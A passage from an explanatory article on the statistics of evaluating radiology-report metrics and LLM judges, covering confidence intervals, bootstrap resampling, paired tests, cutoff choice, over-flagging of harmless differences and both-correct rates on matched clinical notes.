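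CheXbert-F1 comes closest to a clear positive result, but without the uncertainty category its difference falls to 1.33, with an interval from −1.1 to 3.8.

#### Why overlap is a poor test

Readers often skip this calculation and check whether the two published intervals overlap. If the intervals don't overlap, the difference is statistically significant. But *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on health surveys, points out that two intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant.

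Suppose a metric averages 70 ± 4 on serious errors and 76 ± 4 on harmless variations. The intervals, 66 to 74 and 72 to 80, overlap, but the interval for the difference is 6 ± √(4² + 4²), or 0.3 to 11.7, which excludes zero. The two intervals stop overlapping only when the averages differ by more than 4 + 4 = 8 points, while a difference of more than 5.7 points is enough to exclude zero. Checking for overlap in effect assumes that one average is at the top of its range while the other is at the bottom, which rarely happens by chance.

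*Contrasting Diversity Values*, a simulation study for ecologists, measured how strict it is to call two samples different only when their 95% intervals don't overlap. In one set of simulations, where both samples came from the same kind of population, the intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time, so the check gave a false alarm in about 0.5% of cases instead of the intended 5%. With 84% intervals, the false alarm rate was much closer to 5%. Using 84% intervals works for two independent samples, but not for two metrics scored on the same pairs, because their correlation also matters.

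Li and colleagues chose not to run significance tests because they did not aim to rank the metrics in an absolute sense. This is a fair reason not to test whether GREEN beats AlignScore, since the two use their scales differently. It is a weaker reason not to test whether a single metric's two averages differ, because that comparison involves no ranking and is directly relevant to their conclusion that many metrics cannot tell significant errors from insignificant ones.

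### Pairs that share a reference report

Pairs can share a reference report as well as a category, since each of the 70 reference reports appears in almost six pairs on average. If one reference is unusually long, a metric that counts shared words may give a high score to every pair made from it. Six pairs from one report therefore provide less information than six pairs from different reports.

Statisticians call such groups clusters. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models on three tests, with and without an adjustment for clusters. The adjustment roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, from 0.44 to 1.34. It nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

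The effect depends on the size of the clusters and on how similar the scores within them are. For clusters of equal size, the interval widens by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of pairs per cluster and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same cluster. If all 70 references appear in both sets, each supplies about 2.9 pairs to a set of 200. A correlation of 0.3 would then make the interval 25% wider than if the 200 pairs were independent. A correlation of 1 would make it 70% wider, as if the set contained only 70 pairs.

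A simple way to allow for this is the bootstrap, which imitates a repeat of the test by drawing from the data at hand. For the 400 pairs, a bootstrap by reference report would work as follows:

1. Draw 70 references at random from the 70 available, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will come up twice or more and others not at all.
2. Each time a reference comes up, include all of its pairs from both sets.
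3. Calculate the Discriminative Score, the Robustness Score and their difference.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Resampling whole references preserves any link between the pairs made from them. It also keeps each reference's serious errors together with its harmless variations, so the interval for the difference accounts for any matching between the two sets. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can resample whole clusters in this way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of the same question are not independent, and Ghafouri's study of health-record agents resamples by task for the same reason.

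Ignoring such links can make confidence intervals much too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Correct intervals would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the reported ones.

Resampling the references would still treat the 20 categories as fixed. A mixed model can instead estimate how much scores vary between references, between categories and within them, and include all three in the uncertainty. NIST found that such models often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, though they rely on more assumptions. One common assumption is that scores are equally similar within every cluster. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that this is only an approximation when some clusters contain near-duplicates and others do not.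 That could easily happen here, since a short reference leaves less room for six different alterations than a long one.

None of these methods can be applied to the published tables, because they require each pair's score and the reference it came from.

### Bootstraps and paired tests in the later study

Lu and colleagues turned each evaluator's output into a verdict of significant or insignificant, and they had the results for every pair. They calculated intervals for the percentage of correct verdicts from 10,000 bootstrap samples of the test cases. These intervals reflect variation between pairs, which the original intervals do not. Most of the intervals for an evaluator's average over both sets extend three to five percentage points on either side.

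They drew single cases, not whole references. CRIMSON was right on 75% of the serious errors, with an interval of ±6.0. The ordinary formula for 200 independent cases gives the same result:

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/200) = 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

If an evaluator tends to be right or wrong on several pairs from the same reference, the interval should be wider.

Lu and colleagues compared evaluators using a paired randomization test. If two evaluators were equally good, chance would decide which was right when they disagreed. The test simulates this by randomly swapping their results, case by case, and recalculating the difference between their averages. It repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of rounds that produce a difference at least as large as the real one.

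Suppose evaluators A and B disagree on 40 of 400 cases, with A right on 28 and B on 12. A's average is then higher by 16/400, or 4 percentage points. The other 360 cases, on which both are right or both are wrong, do not affect the difference, so randomly swapping the two evaluators' results is equivalent to tossing a coin 40 times. A split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 occurs in about 1.7% of sets of 40 tosses, so the difference is significant at the 5% level. But if each average had an interval of ±4 points, the two intervals would overlap considerably, and the formula for independent samples would give a difference of 4 ± 5.7 points, which includes zero.

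A study that makes many comparisons will find some significant differences by luck. Eleven metrics form 55 pairs, and if all the metrics were equally good, a 5% threshold would produce almost three false positives on average. Lu and colleagues therefore applied the Holm correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, or 0.0009 for 55. If it passes, the next is compared with 0.05/54, and so on until one fails. The difference between A and B has a p-value of 0.017, which would not pass if it were the smallest of the 55.

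After this correction, the large gaps between weak similarity-based metrics and the stronger evaluators that use language models remained significant. CRIMSON, FineRadScore and the judge that Lu and colleagues trained from MedGemma, a small medical language model, did not differ significantly from one another. Their averages differ by a point or less, and Lu and colleagues advise against treating these averages as a definitive ranking.

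The three evaluators may still differ in quality, because a test on 400 cases can easily miss a true difference of two or three points, especially after a correction for many comparisons. To support a claim of equality, researchers would have to decide in advance the largest difference that would not matter, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses equivalence tests of this kind, but Lu and colleagues do not report any.

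### Ten pairs and perfect scores

The results for single categories are much less certain than the overall averages, because each uses only ten pairs per set. Li and colleagues publish no intervals for them. If the scores within a category had a standard deviation of 20, the interval for the difference between two averages of ten pairs would be about ±19. CheXbert-F1's difference of 29.41 for uncertainty would exceed that margin, but its difference of 14.61 for negation would not. The 20 categories and nine metrics also give 180 such differences, some of which will be large by chance.

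BLEU averaged 0.00 on the ten harmless pairs that reword severity. BLEU cannot go below zero, so all ten scores must have been zero or very close to it. Their standard deviation is therefore practically zero, and the usual formula gives a confidence interval from 0 to 0. This interval understates the uncertainty, because ten pairs are too few to rule out higher scores on other such pairs. If 30% of all such pairs scored above zero, a sample of ten would still contain none of them about once in 35 tries.

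The bootstrap interval for a percentage of correct verdicts also has zero width when that percentage is 100%. In one of Lu and colleagues' tests, Hulu-Med-32B, a medical language model, labeled all 200 serious errors correctly, and they report an interval of ±0.0. The bootstrap draws only from the observed results, so if these contain no mistakes, all 10,000 samples will also score 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, discuss several intervals that avoid this. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the result behind the formula with 1.96.) The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, asks how low the true rate could be before a perfect result became too unlikely. For 200 correct out of 200, it solves

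p²⁰⁰ = 0.025,

which gives p = 0.982. An evaluator that is right 98.2% of the time would still have a 2.5% chance of getting all 200 right, so the interval runs from 98.2% to 100%. The Wilson interval uses an approximation that works better near 0% and 100% than the usual formula. The Bayesian interval starts by treating every true rate as equally likely and then updates on the data.

| Result | Bootstrap or usual formula | Exact interval starts at | Wilson interval starts at | Bayesian interval starts at |
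|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 out of 10 | 100% | 69.2% | 72.2% | 71.5% |
| 25 out of 25 | 100% | 86.3% | 86.7% | 86.8% |
| 200 out of 200 | 100% | 98.2% | 98.1% | 98.2% |

When results are near-perfect, the usual formula can also give an interval that extends past 100%. For 24 correct out of 25, it gives 96% ± 7.7 percentage points, which puts the upper limit at 103.7%.

Bowyer and colleagues also tested the methods on simulated data for which they knew the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% even in small samples, while the exact interval tended to be wider than necessary. When the questions came in clusters, adjusting the standard error as Miller suggests was not enough in small samples, and only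 a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals of about the right width.

Miller considers the usual formula adequate for large tests and the bootstrap unnecessary in most cases. Bowyer and colleagues agree for tests with thousands of questions, but advise against the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred. The medical report test has 200 pairs per set, so the choice of method can matter, mainly for results near 0% or 100%. At a rate of 75%, the usual formula and the Wilson interval give endpoints less than a percentage point apart. The choice matters much more for a category with ten pairs, or for the Open-i test, which has 25 in each set.

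Lu and colleagues report no intervals for the Open-i test, in which four evaluators labeled all 50 pairs correctly. CRIMSON missed two of the 25 serious errors, so it scored 92% on that set and the others scored 100%. The exact interval is 74% to 99% for 23 out of 25 and 86% to 100% for 25 out of 25. A paired test between CRIMSON and any of the others would use only the two missed cases. If each miss were equally likely to come from either evaluator, both would come from the same one half the time, so the p-value would be 0.5.

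## From average scores to significant-or-not verdicts

An average score does not show how many of the 200 serious errors a metric recognized. Lu and colleagues therefore turned the test into a classification task. For each of the 400 pairs, an evaluator has to decide whether the difference is significant, and they count how often it is right on each set:

discrimination accuracy (D) = significant-error pairs labeled significant / 200

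robustness accuracy (R) = insignificant-variation pairs labeled insignificant / 200

Higher is better for both, but lower is better for the Discriminative Score. Extreme scores also lose their influence, because each wrong verdict counts as one mistake.

If we treat a verdict of "significant" as a positive result on a diagnostic test, the accuracy D corresponds to the test's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive. The accuracy R corresponds to its specificity, the share of people without the disease who test negative. As with a diagnostic test, it is easy to do well on just one of the two.

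| Evaluator | D | R | Average | Gap between D and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "significant" | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Always answers "insignificant" | 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Right about four pairs in five in each set | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Lu and colleagues report the average of the discriminative and robustness scores and the gap between them, and treat a large gap as a sign of bias toward one answer. Random guessing also tends to produce a small gap, so a small gap means little unless the average is well above 50.

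### Choosing a cutoff for numeric metrics

A metric such as BLEU returns a number, so it needs a cutoff. Pairs that score below it count as significant and the rest as insignificant. Raising the cutoff catches more serious errors but also condemns more harmless rewordings. An invented metric might give these results:

| Cutoff | D | R | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 95 | 40 |
| 80 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
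| 90 | 92 | 45 | 45 |

Lu and colleagues choose the cutoff at which the worse of the two accuracies is as high as possible:

chosen cutoff = the θ that maximizes min(D at θ, R at θ)

Here that is 80. The rule prevents a metric from earning a good result by sacrificing one set to the other.

The paper describes no separate data for choosing the cutoffs, and the results suggest that they were chosen on the same 400 pairs used for testing. D and R are exactly equal for six metrics, which would be very unlikely if the cutoffs had come from other data.

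Tuning on the test data usually inflates a result, because the cutoff adapts to chance features of those pairs. The effect should be small with this rule, because it barely uses the labels. At a cutoff of 80, the invented metric scores 140 of the 200 serious errors below the cutoff and 140 of the 200 harmless variations above it. The other 60 harmless variations are also below it, so 200 of the 400 pairs fall below the cutoff. Half the pairs fall below it whenever D equals R. Unless many pairs have the same score, the rule therefore amounts to calling the lower-scoring half of the pairs significant.

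The larger problem is that the cutoff may not work on other data. A cutoff that suits the shortened harmless pairs of Li and colleagues could be far too low for full reports. Lu and colleagues could have tested this by choosing each cutoff on their 4,000 synthetic pairs and applying it unchanged to the original 400.

| Metric | D | R | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 19.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| BERTScore | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
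| RadGraph-F1 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| RaTEScore | 35.5 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| GREEN | 53.5 | 41.5 | 47.5 |
| CheXbert | 47.0 | 49.0 | 48.0 |
| AlignScore | 51.0 | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| RadFact | 80.0 | 56.0 | 68.0 |
| FineRadScore | 86.5 | 68.5 | 77.5 |
| CRIMSON | 75.0 | 80.5 | 77.8 |

The first four metrics do much worse than chance, mainly because the harmless pairs differ more in wording. GREEN, CheXbert and AlignScore are close to chance. The three best use a language model to compare the content of the reports. RadFact splits both reports into single findings and checks whether the other report supports each one. *FineRadScore* (2024) prompts a language model for the fewest line-by-line corrections that would make the candidate match the reference, and for the severity of each. Lu and colleagues count a severity of 2 or more as significant.

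GREEN also uses a language model, but its score works poorly with a cutoff. One significant error gives a score of 0.50 if there is one matched finding and 0.80 if there are four, so the same error can score above or below the cutoff. GREEN scores also tend to cluster at a few round values, such as 0.50 or 0.75. Moving the cutoff past one of these values changes the verdict on many pairs at once, which probably explains why GREEN's D and R are 12 points apart.

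CRIMSON's score has the same weakness in principle. It runs from just above −1 to 1, and 0 means that the candidate report is no more useful than a template describing a normal X-ray. Zero is a natural reference point for the quality of a whole report, but not for deciding whether the report contains a significant error. If the only abnormal finding is a 3-cm mass, reporting it as 8 cm gives a score of 0.5. If the report also describes three other findings of the same weight correctly, the score rises to (3 × 0.5 + 0.25)/(4 × 0.5) = 0.875. A cutoff has to be close to 1 to catch the error in both reports.

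Both metrics list errors before they calculate a score, and using the list directly would avoid the problem. On the ReXVal reports, Baharoon and colleagues found that GREEN's error count correlated more strongly with radiologists' counts of significant errors than its score did. Kendall's tau was 0.71 to 0.80 for the error count, depending on the group of candidates, and 0.62 to 0.70 for the score.

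### From a list of errors to one verdict

Lu and colleagues used such lists for the LLM judges. In the simpler setting, called one-pass, the judge receives both reports and a single prompt. It must quote each piece of text that contains an error (a span), name the error aspect, and label the span critical, significant or insignificant. The verdict for the pair is "significant" if the judge labels at least one span critical or significant, and "insignificant" if it lists only insignificant spans.

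The published formula does not cover cases where a judge lists no errors. This could easily happen with harmless pairs, since a judge that considers "lesion" and "mass" equivalent may see no error to report. The prompt allows an empty answer, and it would be sensible to score it as "insignificant", because counting it as a mistake would penalize the most tolerant judges. If a judge returned an empty list for 20 of the 200 harmless pairs, the choice between these two scorings would change its R by ten percentage points. For a significant error, an empty list is a miss either way.

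It is unclear from the results how Lu and colleagues handled this case. Untrained MedGemma-4B, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, had a D of 49.0 and an R of 9.0 in one pass, for an average of 29.0. If every pair received one of the two verdicts, reversing them all would raise the average to 71.0. The model's verdicts may have depended on the amount of changed text, as BLEU scores do. But empty or badly formatted answers would also produce an average far below 50 if they counted as mistakes in both sets.

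D has its own gap, because it does not require the judge to find the right error. Suppose a report changes a 3-cm mass to 8 cm, and the judge overlooks the size but wrongly objects to a synonym elsewhere. The verdict is still "significant", so the judge gets credit.

### Why the judges flag too much

With one pass, all eight judges scored higher on D than on R, most of them by a large margin. The last four columns show the results with two passes, where a separate step decided severity.

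| Judge | D, one pass | R, one pass | Average | D, two passes | R, two passes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5 | 84.0 | 87.8 | 98.0 | 51.0 | 74.5 |
| LingShu-32B | 99.5 | 64.0 | 81.8 | 97.5 | 5.5 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0 | 57.5 | 75.8 | 65.0 | 79.5 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 97.0 | 53.5 | 75.3 | 96.5 | 45.0 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5 | 42.5 | 70.5 | 95.0 | 69.5 | 82.3 |
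| Hulu-Med-32B | 100.0 | 23.0 | 61.5 | 96.0 | 52.5 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5 | 8.0 | 52.3 | 95.5 | 9.0 | 52.3 |
| MedGemma-4B | 49.0 | 9.0 | 29.0 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

GPT-5.1 missed only three of the 200 serious errors in one pass, but it also labeled 115 of the 200 harmless variations significant. Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters, answered "significant" almost every time. Lu and colleagues call this pattern discrimination bias, meaning that the judges detect differences readily but do not distinguish the harmless ones.

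The verdict rule contributes to the bias, because a single wrong label is enough to condemn a harmless pair. If a judge lists k harmless spans and wrongly labels each one significant with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of the correct verdict = (1 − p)^k.

If a judge wrongly marks each harmless span as significant with probability p = 0.1, independently of the others, its chance of judging a harmless pair correctly is 90% with one span but only 59% with five. A judge that is right about nine spans in ten can therefore have a mediocre robustness score R if it splits a reworded sentence into many small differences. The same false alarms raise the discriminative score D, because a single one is enough to produce the right verdict on a significant pair.

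The judges may also have a lower threshold for significance than clinicians. In *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrote CT reports and inserted up to seven errors into each, all meant to be significant. Radiologists who did not know what the model had inserted logged 1,582 errors and rated only 29% of them significant. Some of the logged errors may be side effects of the rewriting, so the figure does not directly measure how many of the inserted errors the radiologists considered significant. But it suggests that many errors a language model treats as significant look minor to radiologists.

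Bologna and colleagues provide further evidence from real errors in generated reports. They compared the number of significant errors that judges found with the number that experts had marked, in reports with 1 to 12 marked errors. Most combinations of model and prompt found too many when the experts had marked fewer than six, and too few when they had marked more. The excess in reports with few marked errors resembles over-flagging. However, random inaccuracy in both counts would produce the same pattern, since some reports have very low expert counts because the experts overlooked errors. The comparison also leaves out reports with no marked errors, which are the closest equivalent to the harmless pairs.

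Over-flagging matters more when most differences are harmless, as they probably are in practice. Suppose that 29% of 1,000 differences are significant, as in the CT study, and that the judges keep the same D and R. GPT-5.1 in one pass would flag 286 of the 290 significant differences and 408 of the 710 harmless ones, so only 41% of its warnings would be right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flag 265 significant differences and 114 harmless ones, so 70% of its warnings would be right. On the test, where half the pairs are significant, 63% of GPT-5.1's warnings and 85% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's are right.

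The comparison between judges and numeric metrics is not quite fair, either. Each metric received the cutoff that best balanced its two accuracies, while each judge had to use whatever boundary it inferred from the prompt. GPT-5.1 might have scored much better with a stricter cutoff, but its output offers no way to adjust one. A judge that returns probabilities would allow this. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a model, Jev, which estimates how likely it is that a report supports a statement, contradicts it or does not address it. When the error was changing a present finding to an absent one, Jev's probabilities rated a randomly chosen faulty sentence as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen unchanged one 97.7% of the time. The test did not include harmless rewording, so it does not show whether Jev would wrongly flag that as an error.

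### A separate step for severity

Lu and colleagues tried to reduce the false alarms by splitting the task into two passes. In the first, the judge lists every difference between the reports and assigns each one an aspect. In the second, it receives the reports again with one of these differences and the criteria for its aspect, and rates only the severity of that difference. They took the idea from machine translation, where models that search for errors list too many more often than they miss one. The second pass can dismiss harmless differences but cannot recover errors the first pass missed.

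This worked as intended for GPT-5.1, which accepted 54 more of the harmless variations and missed only seven more of the serious errors. Hulu-Med-32B and MedGemma-4B also improved, but the averages of four other judges fell, and Qwen3-8B's stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best judge with one pass, detected slightly more of the serious errors with two passes but accepted only 51% of the harmless variations, down from 84%.

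The most likely reason for Claude's decline is that the first pass collects all differences, not just errors, which produces more spans and so more chances of a false alarm. The second prompt also labels every span an "identified error", even if it is only a synonym. A judge that evaluates the whole report may more easily recognize that none of the changes matters.

Assigning the wrong aspect can also do harm, because the aspect determines which criteria the judge applies in the second pass. Of the 400 pairs, 60 concern the description of a finding, but when judging in two passes, Claude assigned that aspect 96 times and GPT-5.1 113 times. GPT-5.1 made more of these mistakes and still improved, so they cannot be the main reason the second pass helped GPT-5.1 but hurt Claude.

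Lu and colleagues also point out that Gemini 3 Pro and LingShu-32B often gave answers that fit none of the aspects, and suggest that mistakes in format or classification carried over from one pass to the next. This may partly explain the results, but the two models changed in opposite directions. Gemini became much more lenient and missed 35% of the serious errors, while LingShu called almost everything significant. A second pass seems to shift a judge's threshold for significance by an amount that is hard to predict, so a developer would have to test each model in both settings.

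### Training small judges

Large commercial models are expensive to run on thousands of reports, and hospitals may not want to send patient data to an outside company. Lu and colleagues therefore trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and MedGemma-4B, on their 4,000 synthetic pairs. Half of the pairs contain a significant error and half a harmless variation, so a model that always gave the same answer would be right only half the time.

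Lu and colleagues trained the model in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to reproduce correct answers, including the format and the error spans. The second stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The preferred answer had the correct severity label and the rejected one had the opposite label, so this stage focused on the distinction between significant and insignificant errors. For the two-pass judges, they applied DPO only to the second pass.

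Each cell shows D / R.

| Model and setting | Untrained | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one pass | 96.5 / 8.0 | 90.0 / 19.0 | 86.0 / 39.5 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, two passes | 95.5 / 9.0 | 84.0 / 52.0 | 78.5 / 70.5 | 74.5 |
| MedGemma-4B, one pass | 49.0 / 9.0 | 60.5 / 93.0 | 75.5 / 80.0 | 77.8 |
| MedGemma-4B, two passes | 67.0 / 67.5 | 67.0 / 84.0 | 66.5 / 90.5 | 78.5 |

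Training made all four judges better on average. Qwen3-8B became more tolerant of harmless variations at each stage, going from accepting 18 of 200 to 141 in two passes. It lost some of its ability to detect errors, but that loss was smaller than its gain in tolerance.

With MedGemma-4B in one pass, fine-tuning raised the average from 29.0 to 76.8, and DPO added only one more point. DPO mostly shifted the boundary between significant and insignificant verdicts, raising D by 15 points and lowering R by 13. That trade can still be worthwhile, because a judge that misses 40% of serious errors is hard to trust even if it rarely flags harmless differences.

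With two passes, MedGemma-4B had the highest average of the trained judges, but its D never rose above 67.0, so it still missed a third of the serious errors. This may be because the first pass overlooked many errors that training the second pass could not recover.

Its average is slightly higher than CRIMSON's 77.8, but the difference is not statistically significant. The comparison also depends on treating a missed serious error and a false alarm over a harmless variation as equally bad. CRIMSON detected 8.5 percentage points more of the serious errors and accepted 10 points fewer of the harmless variations. It is therefore the better choice if missing a serious error is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm (10/8.5). Most clinicians would probably put the ratio much higher.

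The trained judge and CRIMSON also fail on different pairs. The judge accepted all the harmless additions, while CRIMSON accepted half. In the contradiction group, the judge accepted 80% of the harmless pairs and CRIMSON accepted 30%. But CRIMSON was better at detecting significant errors of size, terminology and uncertainty, so it is the safer choice for a developer who worries about errors such as a 3-cm mass being reported as 8 cm.

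Lu and colleagues write that their best trained judges surpass medical models with 32 billion parameters. These judges do balance D and R better, but LingShu-32B had a higher average than any of the trained judges, scoring 81.8 in one pass without any extra training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about nine points more than the best trained judge.

The trained judges also had an advantage on this test, because the synthetic pairs follow patterns drawn from the 400 test pairs. The trained judges could learn conventions of the test that untrained judges were not shown, such as which omissions count as harmless. Some of the improvement may therefore come from matching this test's labels more than from better clinical judgment.

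### Near-perfect scores on Open-i

To test whether the training worked on other reports, Lu and colleagues used the 50 Open-i pairs, 25 of each kind. GPT-5.5 wrote the altered versions so that no evaluator would judge text it had written, and clinicians reviewed every pair.

Every evaluator except CRIMSON detected all the serious errors, so the more interesting change was in R. For the three untrained judges, the table gives the main test result with one pass, then with two.

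| Evaluator | R, main test | R, Open-i |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0 or 9.0 | 76.0 |
| MedGemma-4B | 9.0 or 67.5 | 92.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.0 or 51.0 | 100.0 |
| RadFact | 56.0 | 100.0 |
| FineRadScore | 68.5 | 100.0 |
| CRIMSON | 80.5 | 100.0 |

Qwen3-8B accepted fewer than one in ten of the harmless variations in the main test but 19 of the 25 from Open-i, without any training in between. Its over-flagging in the main test must therefore depend partly on the pairs used there, which often consist of short fragments with most of the wording changed. Open-i's reports are simpler, and the harmless edits may also have been smaller.

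The high scores leave little room to measure the effect of training. Qwen3-8B went from 19 to 24 correct harmless pairs and MedGemma-4B from 23 to 25. The trained judges kept their ability to detect errors in a second collection, but 50 easy pairs cannot show how they would handle difficult ones.

### Newer judges

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so Lu and colleagues' figures for these models do not describe the best judges now available. Newer models may over-flag less, but nobody appears to have published results for them on the same 400 pairs. Limited access may be one reason. On their project page, Li and colleagues describe the dataset as under review and ask researchers to request early access by email.

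Developers of newer judges have used other test sets, so their results are not comparable with D and R. Corbière and colleagues built RadMatch, which extracts the findings from both reports, matches them, and assigns each error one of four levels of urgency. All but the lowest level count as significant, so a verdict could depend on whether a report has at least one such error, with no need for a score cutoff. Radiologists who checked its decisions on 60 studies confirmed 93.6% of the errors it counted. This shows that it counted few false errors, but measuring R would also require testing it on harmless rewordings and counting the reports in which it found no significant errors.

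## Judging the faulty and the sound version of the same case

D and R are averages over separate sets of report pairs, so they cannot show whether an evaluator tells apart two versions of the same case. Suppose two judges each assess ten cases, once with an error and once without. Both flag seven of the ten faulty versions and clear seven of the ten sound ones, but they differ in how many cases they judge correctly in both versions.

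| Verdicts on the two versions of a case | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the faulty version, clears the sound one | 7 | 4 |
| Flags both | 0 | 3 |
| Clears both | 0 | 3 |
| Clears the faulty version, flags the sound one | 3 | 0 |

Judge A always gives the two versions different verdicts, but in three cases it rates the faulty version as better. Judge B gives both versions the same verdict in six cases out of ten.

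### Two measures for matched cases

The both-correct rate counts only the first row of the table:

both-correct rate = cases with both versions judged correctly / all cases

Judge A gets both versions of a case right in 70% of pairs, and judge B does so in 40%. The idea for this measure comes from Gardner and colleagues, who credit a model with a group of similar examples only if it gets every one right. Zhang and Beheshti adapted it to pairs of clinical notes.

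The both-correct rate cannot exceed the lower of sensitivity (the share of faulty versions flagged) and specificity (the share of sound versions cleared), because each case needs a success of both kinds. It also has a lower limit, which Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, derive by counting. Each judge above gave 14 correct verdicts on ten cases, so at least four cases must have two correct verdicts. In general,

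sensitivity + specificity − 1 ≤ both-correct rate ≤ lower of sensitivity and specificity.

Judges A and B are at the two extremes. If a judge's verdicts on the two versions were independent, its both-correct rate would be sensitivity × specificity, or 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. A judge that tossed a coin for every version would get 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

In one pass over the 400 report pairs, GPT-5.1 scored D = 98.5 and R = 42.5, an average of 70.5. Li and colleagues do not state that the two sets were matched versions of the same 200 cases. If they were, GPT-5.1's both-correct rate would be between 41.0% and 42.5%, far below its average. MedGemma-4B averaged only 67.3 in two passes, but its two accuracies were almost equal (67.0 and 67.5), so under the same assumption its both-correct rate could be anywhere from 34.5% to 67.0%. MedGemma-4B might therefore handle more cases correctly despite its lower average.

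The second measure, paired discrimination, subtracts the false alarms:

paired discrimination = share of faulty versions flagged − share of their sound versions flagged

Cases in which a judge flags both versions or neither cancel out, so this difference also equals the both-correct rate minus the share of cases in which the judge gets both versions wrong. Judges A and B both score 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3 and 0.4 − 0). A judge that flags everything scores 0 (1 − 1), and one that decides by coin toss scores 0 on average.

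Paired discrimination shows how much more often a judge flags a case because of the error, and the both-correct rate shows how often it flags the faulty version of a case and also passes the sound one. If every sound version has one faulty counterpart, paired discrimination equals sensitivity + specificity − 1. A researcher can therefore calculate it without knowing which versions belong together, but needs that information to calculate the both-correct rate.

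### Fifteen models on pairs of clinical notes

Zhang and Beheshti tested 15 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of paired clinical notes in three languages. Each model read one note at a time and judged whether it contained an error. It had no reference for comparison and had to rely on medical knowledge. Each model ran with two prompts, one of which told it to prefer "no error" in doubtful cases, and with two settings for the randomness of its answers.

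Thirteen of the 15 models had an average both-correct rate below 25%. The table shows six of the models. Its last column applies the formula above to the published averages, which include some notes without a partner, so the values are approximate.

| Model | Faulty notes flagged | Correct notes cleared | Both-correct rate | Paired discrimination (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 69.4% | 51.4% | 28.0% | 0.21 |
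| UltraMedical 70B | 47.0% | 73.5% | 25.7% | 0.21 |
| MedGemma 27B | 61.2% | 56.0% | 23.1% | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 85.2% | 21.0% | 10.2% | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% | 10.9% | 7.1% | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94.2% | 7.2% | 4.6% | 0.01 |

Many of these models had respectable F1 scores, because a model can score well on F1 by flagging almost every note. On a set with equal numbers of faulty and correct notes, a model that flags every note has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 score of 0.67, but its both-correct rate is zero. On the largest of the four sets, the three models with the highest F1 scores had the three lowest both-correct rates, between 4.5% and 5.9%.

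Most of the 13 models are better described as discriminating weakly and flagging too much than as falling below random discrimination, which is how Zhang and Beheshti describe them. A fair coin judges both notes correctly 25% of the time, the highest rate random flagging can reach. A judge that flags 90% of notes at random gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, and one that bases its verdict only on the sentences the two notes share gets 0%, but none of the three can tell the notes apart. Gemma 3-27B's both-correct rate is far below the coin's, yet it discriminates slightly better, because it flags faulty notes slightly more often than correct ones.

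In all 60 combinations of model and test set, the both-correct rate was also below sensitivity × specificity, by about a quarter on average. This would be expected when two notes share nearly all their text, since a model that flags one will tend to flag the other. The Japanese set may exaggerate the effect because its 190 faulty notes share only 105 correct ones, so a model that wrongly flags one correct note can fail several pairs.

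Zhang and Beheshti also ran GPT-5 mini, a small commercial model from August 2025, on the largest set. Its both-correct rate was 42.3%, compared with 24.3% for the best of the 15 other models tested on that set. This is still below the 47.1% expected if its verdicts on the two notes were independent. Newer models may do considerably better.

The results also depend heavily on the prompt, the randomness setting and the language. Llama 3.1-70B's both-correct rate on one English set ranged from 9.0% to 45.2% across the four combinations of prompt and randomness setting. Qwen 3-8B flagged 36% of the notes in Chinese but 69% of those in Japanese. A single run in one language is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave with other settings or in other languages.

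#### The right sentence, the wrong verdict

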